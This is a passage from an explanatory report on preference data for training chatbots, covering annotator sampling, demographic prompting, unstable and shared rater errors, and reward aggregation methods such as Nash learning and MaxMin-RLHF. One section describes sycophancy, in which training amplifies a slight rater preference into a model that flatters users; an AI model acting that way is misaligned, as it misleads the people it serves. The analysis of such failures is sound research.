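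It is hard to find out how common each value is in the population. A census mostly records facts that governments need for planning, such as how many people live in a household. Questions about belief are more sensitive, and their results depend more on wording. The census of England and Wales includes a voluntary question on religion, but the American census has no question on religion. Neither covers other values, so developers have no official targets for them, just as they have none for political party or AI use.

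Survey data can fill some of these gaps. A developer could ask annotators a few questions from the Integrated Values Survey, the source for PLURAL, and weight the annotators to match the survey's national results. But annotators might answer differently on a website than in a face-to-face interview, and the developer would then be weighting for that difference as if it were a difference in values.

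An inexact target can still be useful, because the error it causes in the result is the target's own error multiplied by the gap between the groups. If a pool has 30 points too few religious people, and religious and irreligious people differ by 20 points on a question, the unweighted result is off by 6 points. Weighting to a survey that overstates the share of religious people by 3 points would reduce that error to 0.6 points.

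### Asking a language model to play the part

Some researchers have tried to represent groups that are hard to recruit by telling a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. This method, called demographic prompting, is cheaper than recruitment, but it can replace recruitment only if the model's answers shift in the same direction as the group's real answers and by about the same amount.

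Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 openly available models, using five-point ratings from 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared the probability that a model gave to each point on the scale with the spread of answers from the matching human group.

Without a profile, the models came closest to white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved base models, which have only learned to continue text, closer to every group. It moved instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, closer to white annotators and men but further from Black and Asian annotators and from women. On offensiveness, a Black profile increased these models' distance from Black annotators by the equivalent of moving 30% of a model's probability one step in the wrong direction.

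The models seem to have applied stereotypes. The table compares each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change a profile produced in instruction-tuned models. Ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and group | Real difference | Change after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Offensiveness, white annotators | −1.8 | −2.6 |
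| Politeness, Asian annotators | −2.7 | +2.9 |

Women and men gave almost the same average ratings for offensiveness, but the women simulated by the models were more sensitive. A developer who used simulated women to make up for a shortage of real ones would add a gender gap that the human data did not contain. For Asian annotators judging politeness, the same correction would move the ratings in the wrong direction.

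The human figures are imprecise because each text had only about six ratings, divided among several groups. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so leading commercial systems might behave differently. But the larger models in this set were no better at using the profiles, even though they matched human ratings more closely overall. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompting should not replace recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

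Other experiments had mixed results. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Google model the profiles of DIVE's raters, the correlation between the model's scores and the raters' scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is a clear improvement but still weak.

Giving a model a more detailed demographic profile does not reliably improve its agreement with human annotators. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five models and five tasks. They mostly measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement usually peaked with one to three traits and was lower with the full set. For judging toxicity, the best prompt for one model used politics and LGBTQ status, and raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.32. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and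 adding race cut one model's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

Short profiles may do better partly because there are more of them to choose from. With eight traits there are 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best of the 56 is more likely to score well by luck. The best combination also varied by task and model. To find it, a developer would need real judgements from the groups in question, which removes much of the saving.

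## What the sample is asked: missing options, unstable judgements and shared errors

Even in a perfectly representative sample, annotators can choose only among the replies they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the developer's model writes four secular replies, religious annotators will pick the one they dislike least. Giving their choices more weight would change the ranking of those four replies but would not reveal that anyone wanted a religious one.

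### Answers that models rarely write

The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of how often this happens. The researchers put together 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a wedding toast to a groom the speaker once dated. For each prompt, participants in their five-country YouGov survey chose among four short answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. One was the model's default reply. The researchers picked the other three by hand from a batch written to reflect different values, taking one from each side and a balanced one.

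For 70% of the prompts, the values came from the work of Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that answers to the World Values Survey differ mainly along two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance of minorities. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, these two dimensions divided participants more than views on gender roles or individualism did.

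The researchers scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival-oriented one, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, people's averages varied widely around the middle. The countries looked much alike, although these dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. National differences on questions about God or patriotism may therefore not carry over to everyday requests. This is a reason for caution about datasets such as PLURAL that derive preferences from values surveys.

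The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. On the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both.

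The other 59% may still like what chatbots write, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. Americans picked that answer over three others 61% of the time, and Indians 35%, so it evidently suits many Americans. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it, since it usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers and gave that side an extra option. But the exclusion makes the survey stronger evidence that people's tastes vary than that most people are unhappy with the default. When the researchers put the default choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

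### Why running the model again does not help much

Developers usually get several answers to a prompt by running a model repeatedly, since its choice of words is partly random. On average across the models, only 15% of the sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. (The researchers also say that 60–80% of sets lacked such an answer, but their averages imply 85% and 70%.) Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

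If a model has a chance q of writing a traditional answer each time, the chance that a set of n answers contains at least one is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 4%, a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including at least one such answer. Raising that chance to 60% would take a set of 23, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare.

Negatively correlated sampling avoids this problem by making an answer less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. The researchers did this by prompting a single model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values", without saying which values.

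| Share of four-answer sets that include | Separate runs | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional answer | 15% | 60% |
| A survival-oriented answer | 30% | 53% |

Many sets still lacked one or the other. For the first message of each conversation in Community Alignment, the researchers used three answers written this way and one default Llama answer.

### What PRISM's comparisons could not teach

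To test whether missing options affect training, the researchers prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts. Llama wrote the first set in separate runs. The second set was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Llama wrote the third set using negatively correlated sampling.

GPT-4o, not PRISM's participants, then chose the winner in each comparison. It acted like an annotator who judges by a single value, for example by always picking the more traditional answer. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models with four methods. Three, including DPO, changed the model itself, and the fourth put ten examples in the prompt. Finally, GPT-4o judged whether the steered model expressed the chosen value more than the original did.

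The retrained models won only about half the time with the first two sets of answers, no better than chance, but about 70–90% of the time with the third. Having 21 models write the answers did not solve the problem, because the models shared the same tendencies.

DPO shows why, because it can learn only from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose both replies to the grieving user are secular, but one mentions prayer in a list of ways to relax. A judge looking for traditional values would choose that one, and training would make such passing mentions slightly more common. The training data would still contain no comparison in which a reply built around faith wins.

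The experiment tests whether a model can learn a value, not whether people would prefer the result. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the models, so a model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes about what counts as "traditional" would still have scored well. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's answers matched theirs 86% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78% of the time for survival and self-expression.

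Asking for diverse values may also produce caricatures. A religious annotator might reject a reply that reads like a sermon and choose a well-written secular one, and the developer would wrongly conclude that she prefers secular advice. A simple safeguard, used in the pilot study, is to let participants who like none of the answers describe the one they want, so that researchers can find out what is missing.

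### Unstable judgements

Better options help only if people have a preference among them. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded preferences do not reflect a settled view.

Some stated preferences are non-attitudes, answers that people give only because someone asked. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" answered with a friendly offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. People form other preferences on the spot. Another participant scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant thought of first.

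Non-attitudes can make groups with similar preferences look different. Suppose that in two groups, 80% of the people who have a view prefer answer A to answer B. In the first group everyone has a view, but in the second 40% have none and choose between A and B at random. The measured shares for A would be 80% and 68%, and a developer could mistake the gap for a difference in values.

People can also interpret the same criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering practical steps. If older annotators mostly judged how informative an answer was and younger ones how supportive it was, census weighting would produce a precise average of two different measurements. Asking people the same question twice would not reveal the problem, because each person could answer consistently. The developer would have to ask annotators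 what they took the word to mean, or replace it with something more specific.

To measure instability, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were (36%). In an appendix that covers many more PRISM pairs, the PRISM rate is 55%, so the true level is unclear.

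Some of this variation is reasonable. PRISM's participants scored answers side by side, and a greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the two prompts differed in how much harm they involved. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils.

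The researchers judged the requests within each of the other three pairs to be equivalent, yet 17% of the paired ratings for them differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both requests were for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but they used different technical language. The first version got an average harm rating of 80 and the second 65. If the two requests are equivalent, wording alone moved the average by 15 points, more than many of the gaps between demographic groups that census matching is meant to correct.

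### Would removing inconsistent annotators undo a representative sample?

A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of this on PluriHarms by grouping its prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random batch of that person's ratings

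A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that in simulated panels of five people, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret because the appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, without explaining how these counts relate to the percentage. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the effect of inconsistency is probably smaller than 18.6%. Comparing the filtered panels with random halves would show how much smaller.

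The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address has high variance within the privacy theme, for good reason, while someone who gives both 95 looks consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful. A fairer filter would use repeated ratings of the same prompt.

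Even a good filter could upset the match with the census if it removed some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found no statistically significant link, at the 5% level, between inconsistency and sex, age, ethnicity, education, income, politics or several other traits. They conclude that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups.

With only 97 annotators, however, the test could have missed differences large enough to matter. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other annotators', which is about half the standard deviation across annotators (roughly 0.09). The standard error was 0.024, so the data are also compatible with no gap. If the gap is real, removing annotators with ratios above the median would remove about 59% of the women and 41% of everyone else, and a sample that was half women would end up 41% women.

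A developer can check this by counting who is left after filtering, then reweighting the remaining annotators to match the census. But reweighting would not bring back the opinions that the filter removed, just as it would not for OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT contractors. If the filter keeps the people in every group who see more harm, annotators in the reweighted sample will still report more harm than the public sees.

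Repeating some questions is a fairly cheap way to detect unstable judgements. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which suits contractors who each make 2,000 judgements but not a member of the public who takes a single 20-question survey. For short surveys, a developer could repeat a few questions for everyone and estimate how consistent each group is, rather than each person.

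### Annotators' working conditions

Tiredness or distress could also change what annotators prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that people under sustained strain favour answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. If many annotators work for the same contractor, on the same shifts and with the same upsetting material, their judgements could shift in the same direction.

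The effect on the average would be simple to calculate:

shift = share of judgements made under strain × change in preference that strain causes

If strain affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those judgements, the overall share of judgements favouring that answer rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would not reduce this bias.

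This is still a hypothesis. Most of the published evidence of strain concerns people who moderate violent or abusive content, not people who compare chatbot answers. The proposed audit would examine models' replies to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, for signs that the models had learned an unusually comforting style. It would not inspect workplaces. The authors have planned a pilot on three training stages of one open model but have not run it.

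Even a positive result would not show that strain was the cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, because a company might have wanted a warmer chatbot. A direct test would need annotators' ratings alongside records of their hours and the material they had seen, or an experiment that assigned people to different conditions. A representative sample of people who each spend an hour on the task might avoid the strain of a long contract, but the benefit would come from spreading out the work rather than from matching the census.

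### Errors that every group makes

Raters make some errors even when they are not strained or confused, because people naturally find certain bad answers convincing. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with Prolific participants and models that are now old. One group scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked, while another marked specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although a wrong answer can do more damage than a refusal.

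The researchers then told the models to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Participants missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Across all the answers, the correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score was 0.68. This does not prove that confidence raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare the participants' judgements with their own checks.

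Asking about accuracy separately only partly solved the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed participants an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Participants rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, even though they were instructed to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their overall impression of the answer had influenced their judgement of its facts.

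Errors are harder to catch in specialist work. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) draws on the history of machine translation, where crowdworkers agreed poorly with expert annotators and sometimes did worse than automatic quality metrics. Someone who can't read the source language can judge whether a translation reads smoothly, but not whether it leaves out a sentence. Non-experts presumably have the same problem with a long proof or a large program.

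Weighting can't correct an error that every group makes equally. Suppose answer A is confident but contains a mistake that would put some people off if they noticed it. If overlooking the mistake raises support for A by 15 points among both young and older people, it raises overall support by 15 points however the two groups are weighted.

| | Census share | Share of the pool | Would choose A if they saw the mistake | Actually choose A |
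|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Older | 70% | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The unweighted pool shows 47% support for A. Census weights reduce this to 41%, which corrects the surplus of young people. But only 26% of the population would choose A if they saw the mistake, so the full 15-point error remains. In general, if each group's measured share is its true share t plus the same error b, and the weights w add up to 1:

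Σ w(t + b) = Σ wt + b

The error b comes through unchanged whatever the weights are.

If groups make different errors, the mix of people matters again, and a representative sample can do better or worse than a convenience pool. Suppose graduates miss a mistake 30% of the time and everyone else misses it 50% of the time. In a pool like Anthropic's general workers, where 64% had a degree, 37% of annotators would miss it. In a sample that matched American adults, 33% of whom have a degree, 43% would miss it. Hosking and colleagues do not compare demographic groups, so their experiment cannot show whether errors differ between them. Pew's tests of online panels suggest that careless answers, at least, are more common in some groups, since errors were much larger for young and Hispanic adults.

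The taste for flattery seen in HUMAINE may be another shared error. An earlier study by Sharma and colleagues (2023), summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with their own views. This preference can lead models to tell users what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and annotators in every group choose the flattering one 53% of the time. The reward model then scores it 0.12 higher. If reinforcement learning works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by:

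exp(score gap / τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With τ at 1, the trained model flatters the user 53% of the time, the same rate at which annotators choose the flattering answer. With τ at 0.1, it does so 77% of the time. Real training is more complicated than this two-answer example, but a 3-point error in the data can become a larger error in the model.

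A shared preference is not always clearly an error. People may enjoy a compliment or sincerely want a longer answer, and a developer that removed every such preference would be overruling the public it sampled. But length can also hide mistakes, because a longer answer makes more claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers in their study tended to be shorter and contained fewer factual errors.

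Researchers could separate taste from error by splitting a representative sample at random and showing both halves the same answers, with the mistakes marked for only one half. If 41% chose answer A without the marks and 26% chose it with them, the 15-point difference would estimate how much of A's support came from people who had not noticed the mistake. If both halves chose A equally often, its support would probably reflect taste.

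## Combining the answers: why a representative sample can still produce a majority's model

Suppose a developer's sample matches the population's preferences exactly, and everyone in it has a settled view and overlooks no mistakes. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A language model trained only to maximise that score will give A every time.

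As Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the model gives everyone A however small the majority for A, so when the majority is small, a slight shift in opinion can switch everyone to B. Sampling error therefore matters most when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 51% of the population prefers A, about a third of random samples of 300 people will show a majority for B, and the model will then give everyone B.

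In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this result less extreme. As in the flattery example, training multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(score gap / τ). This is because, at the best trade-off between score and penalty, the score minus τ × ln(trained probability / starting probability) is the same for every answer. Here the multiplier is (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/τ).

| Penalty strength τ | Chance of A if the starting model gives it 50% of the time | Chance of A if the starting model gives it 10% of the time |
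|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Only the first figure matches the population, and only when τ is exactly 1 and the starting model has no leaning. The penalty preserves the starting model's habits, which may be unrelated to what the minority wants.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must fall short for some groups. Its lower bound on a group's loss is proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are, times (1 − the group's share of the data). The factor in parentheses is 0.9 for a group with 10% of the data and 0.4 for one with 60%. A representative sample sets these shares to their census values, so the bound is highest for small, distinctive groups.

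The same researchers trained a model on preferences about film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, even though short, positive reviews would have suited both groups.

### When the majority's favourite loses

With three answers, a single reward model can also score another answer above the majority's first choice. Suppose 55% of people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 45% rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows how often each answer beats the others.

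| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by these totals, the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. B therefore comes first, although most people prefer A to B. The best-fitting score for B is 0.53 above A's, which implies that only 37% of people prefer A to B. The true figure is 55%, which the model misses because no three scores can reproduce all three win rates.

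B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank A last. But the result depends heavily on C, an answer that nobody ranks first and everyone ranks below B. If the developer drops C, A wins by 55% to 45%. A also wins if annotators compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

A more representative sample would not change the winner here. B stays first until people who favour A make up two-thirds of the sample, so B wins whether they make up 45% or 65% of it.

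The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who favours A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, leaving A first with 1.10. A participant in a one-off survey is unlikely to know enough to try this, but an organised group voting on a public leaderboard might.

Nash learning from human feedback compares models' answers directly instead of scoring each answer. It looks for a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat on average, and that model may choose at random among several answers. In this example it always gives A, because most people prefer A to each of the other two answers. So the majority gets its favourite, but 45% of people get the answer they like least.

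### What comparisons can't reveal

Whether A or B serves people better on average depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose everyone gets a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from their least favourite. If the 55% who favour A get 0.5 from B, average satisfaction is 0.55 with A and 0.725 with B. If they get only 0.1 from B, B's average drops to 0.505 and A becomes the better choice. The rankings are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only rankings could distinguish them, however many people the developer asked.

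Real choices contain some information about strength of feeling, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how much this helps. They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with β × the difference in satisfaction in place of the difference in scores. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better. The researchers then define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the method delivers, in the worst possible case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

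(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each other answer. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority about 39% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly with one another, so the data show almost no overall preference, even though average satisfaction is 0.19 from A and 0.08 from any other answer.

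Nash learning achieves the limit, so with unlimited data it always delivers at least 43% of the best possible average when β is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only 18% for standard RLHF without a penalty. RLHF with the penalty can do far worse, because the reward model fits the pairs that annotators compare most often, and its scores may be badly wrong for the answers the trained model is allowed to give. In some contrived cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

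These are worst cases, so the loss on ordinary prompts may be much smaller. The researchers also do not settle how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice.

Asking for ratings as well as choices would supply some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares recovers average satisfaction if the ratings measure it accurately. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can give extreme ratings.

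### Answering in proportion

Instead of choosing one winner, a model could give each answer about as often as people favour it. Kim and colleagues do this without knowing which group anyone belongs to. For each answer, they find u, its lowest win rate against any other answer. No more than that share of people can rank the answer first, since anyone who did would choose it in every comparison. They then set:

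probability of an answer = its u / sum of u over all answers

In the three-answer example, u is 55% for A, 45% for B and 0 for C. The model gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, matching people's first choices. The match is looser when half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every answer then has a u of 50%, so the model gives B a third of the time, although it is nobody's first choice. The method guarantees each answer at least 1 / (sum of u) of its proportional share, which in this case is two-thirds.

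A proportional model satisfies fewer people at any one time. With the original 60/40 split, a model that always gives A gives 60% of people the answer they prefer. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B the rest of the time does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because its answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In return, people in both groups sometimes get the answer they prefer. This method benefits directly from a representative sample, because the proportions are right only if the sample matches the population.

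The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But the rate at which it recommended each film was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked that film first, while RLHF never recommended some people's favourites. With a small language model and simulated preferences about style, this minimum ratio rose from 38% under DPO to 50% under the rule. For preferences about the level of expertise, it rose only from 13% to 14%. An OpenAI model supplied the preferences and classified the answers, so neither language-model result shows what people would think of the trained model. Training takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

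### Protecting the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, concentrates on whichever group the model serves worst. It learns a separate reward model for each group, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The procedure starts with a guess at the groups, fits a reward model to each, reassigns the preference data to the reward models that predict them best, and repeats. The language model then learns to maximise the lowest group's result:

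maximise, over possible models: minimum over groups of (expected group score) − τ × KL

In the 60/40 example, suppose each group scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0. Without a penalty, the method gives each answer half the time. It would do the same if the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population, because their sizes don't appear in the formula. A census-representative sample is therefore a poor fit for this method, which needs a balanced sample with enough people in every group to learn that group's preferences.

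Ignoring size also makes the method sensitive to mistakes about who forms a group. If a few careless annotators get their own reward model, they could have as much influence as millions of people. Scores are also hard to compare between groups. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions but makes that group look better off, so the developer has to set a common zero point. One option is to measure each group's gain over the starting model.

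### Scores that record disagreement

The distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model fits both to the comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal distribution. A developer can then avoid divisive answers by ranking answers on a low percentile of their scores, such as the 1st, which only 1% of judgements would fall below. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A is better on average, but its 1st percentile is −1.3 and B's is −0.1, so a cautious developer would choose B.

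The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The figure was 13% for one of the distributional models when answers were ranked by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower. The annotators' disagreement came from their different instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles differences between groups of people.

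Like the proportional rule, this method needs no group labels, but the sample should match the population so that the range reflects the public's disagreement. The range does not show who disagrees, or whether they have the most at stake. Avoiding divisive answers could also produce bland ones, or remove an answer that a small group badly needs.

### A jury of simulated annotators

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes modelling individual annotators and letting the models vote. A developer first learns a few basic reward functions that capture the main ways in which people differ. A set of weights then describes each annotator:

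annotator's score = w₁ × (basic score 1) + w₂ × (basic score 2) + …

When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, a jury of these simulated annotators ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, the developer surveys new people and learns only their weights. Earlier research that Freedman cites suggests ten comparisons per person can be enough to learn them.

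Freedman tested the idea with invented annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities she specified by hand. Juries of 30 considered questions on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from a single century, but in only one of three cases when they came from all three. On gender equality, two rules produced the 16th-century juries' favourite and the other two produced the 20th-century juries' favourite.

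The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. For the mixed juries on gender equality, each rule's most frequent winner came first in only 55–67% of 200 random draws. A developer could reduce this variation with larger juries, or by applying census quotas to the jury itself. Quotas are easier to apply here than in recruitment, because drawing another juror takes almost no effort once the developer has modelled enough people from each group.

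A jury makes the combining rule visible and easy to change, but it does not automatically protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, a large representative jury would still choose A almost every time. The method also requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which many datasets lack. Xu, Santosh and Plank note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

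### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as women and people over 65. The method combines the preferences learned for each of a user's groups. For every group, it aims to ensure that no fixed answer or mixture of answers would beat the model by much among that group's members.

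They tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the remaining ratings to measure satisfaction. The best fixed choice for the worst-served group gave its members 1.28 times the satisfaction they got from ordinary Nash learning. With the new method, the ratio fell to 1.08.

How much this helps depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. Suppose two age groups are equal in size, and 60% of the whole population prefers A. If 65% of older people and 55% of younger people prefer A, both groups still get A, so knowing users' ages changes nothing. If the figures are 75% and 45%, younger people get B, and the share of people who get their preferred answer rises from 60% to 65%. Since demographic traits are often weak predictors, many prompts may resemble the first case. The chatbot also needs data on which groups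 a user belongs to, and some users won't want to share their ethnicity or religion.

The method's error for a group depends on how many of its members the developer samples. The main term of that error shrinks with the square root of that number, as a margin of error does. A representative sample of 5,000 contains only 100 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

### Should everyone count equally?

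Choosing a combining rule also means deciding how much each person should count. The simplest answer is one person, one vote, which a census-representative sample puts into practice directly. This rule doesn't require the developer to judge whose needs matter more, and it limits the influence of people who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

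The objection is that giving everyone an equal vote ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the Pell Grant case, suppose that 80% of students each lose 1 unit of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 10. Students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, although doing so would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). Adding up satisfaction also treats everyone equally, because a unit counts the same whoever receives it. Part of the dispute is therefore whether equal treatment means giving equal weight to people's votes or to their gains and losses.

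Others would go further and give extra weight to a group because it is small or badly served, even if this lowers the average. A minority outvoted on one prompt may be outvoted on thousands of others for the same reason, with no prospect of winning the next time, unlike the losing side in an election. But someone then has to decide which groups qualify. If every ethnic group has equal weight, splitting "Asian" into South Asian and East Asian doubles the total weight of Asian people without changing anyone's opinion.

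Giving extra weight to small groups would be hard to justify when a chatbot is answering a question about pasta. The case is much stronger when a wrong or missing answer could cause someone to miss out on a university place, particularly if the people who would object to the better answer lose almost nothing by it.

### Oversampling without deciding the weights in advance

Before deciding whether to give a small group extra weight, a developer needs a reliable estimate of what the group wants. This calls for oversampling, which means recruiting more of the group's members than its share of the population would justify. The developer can still limit the group's influence to that share, because post-stratification can reweight the responses to match the population.

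Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of its members prefer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. In a sample of 1,000, including 300 members of the minority instead of a proportional 50 reduces the group's margin of error from 14 points to about 6. Census weights then correct overall support for A from 55% in the raw sample to 42.5%, but they also reduce the effective sample size to about 770.

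Group results can be combined in this way only if the groups don't overlap and together cover the whole population, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Someone who is both over 65 and Hispanic can't be counted in both groups, so the developer would have to define groups by combinations of age and ethnicity.

Keeping the group results separate also exposes errors that a correct overall figure can hide. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the population's 50% but misrepresents both groups.

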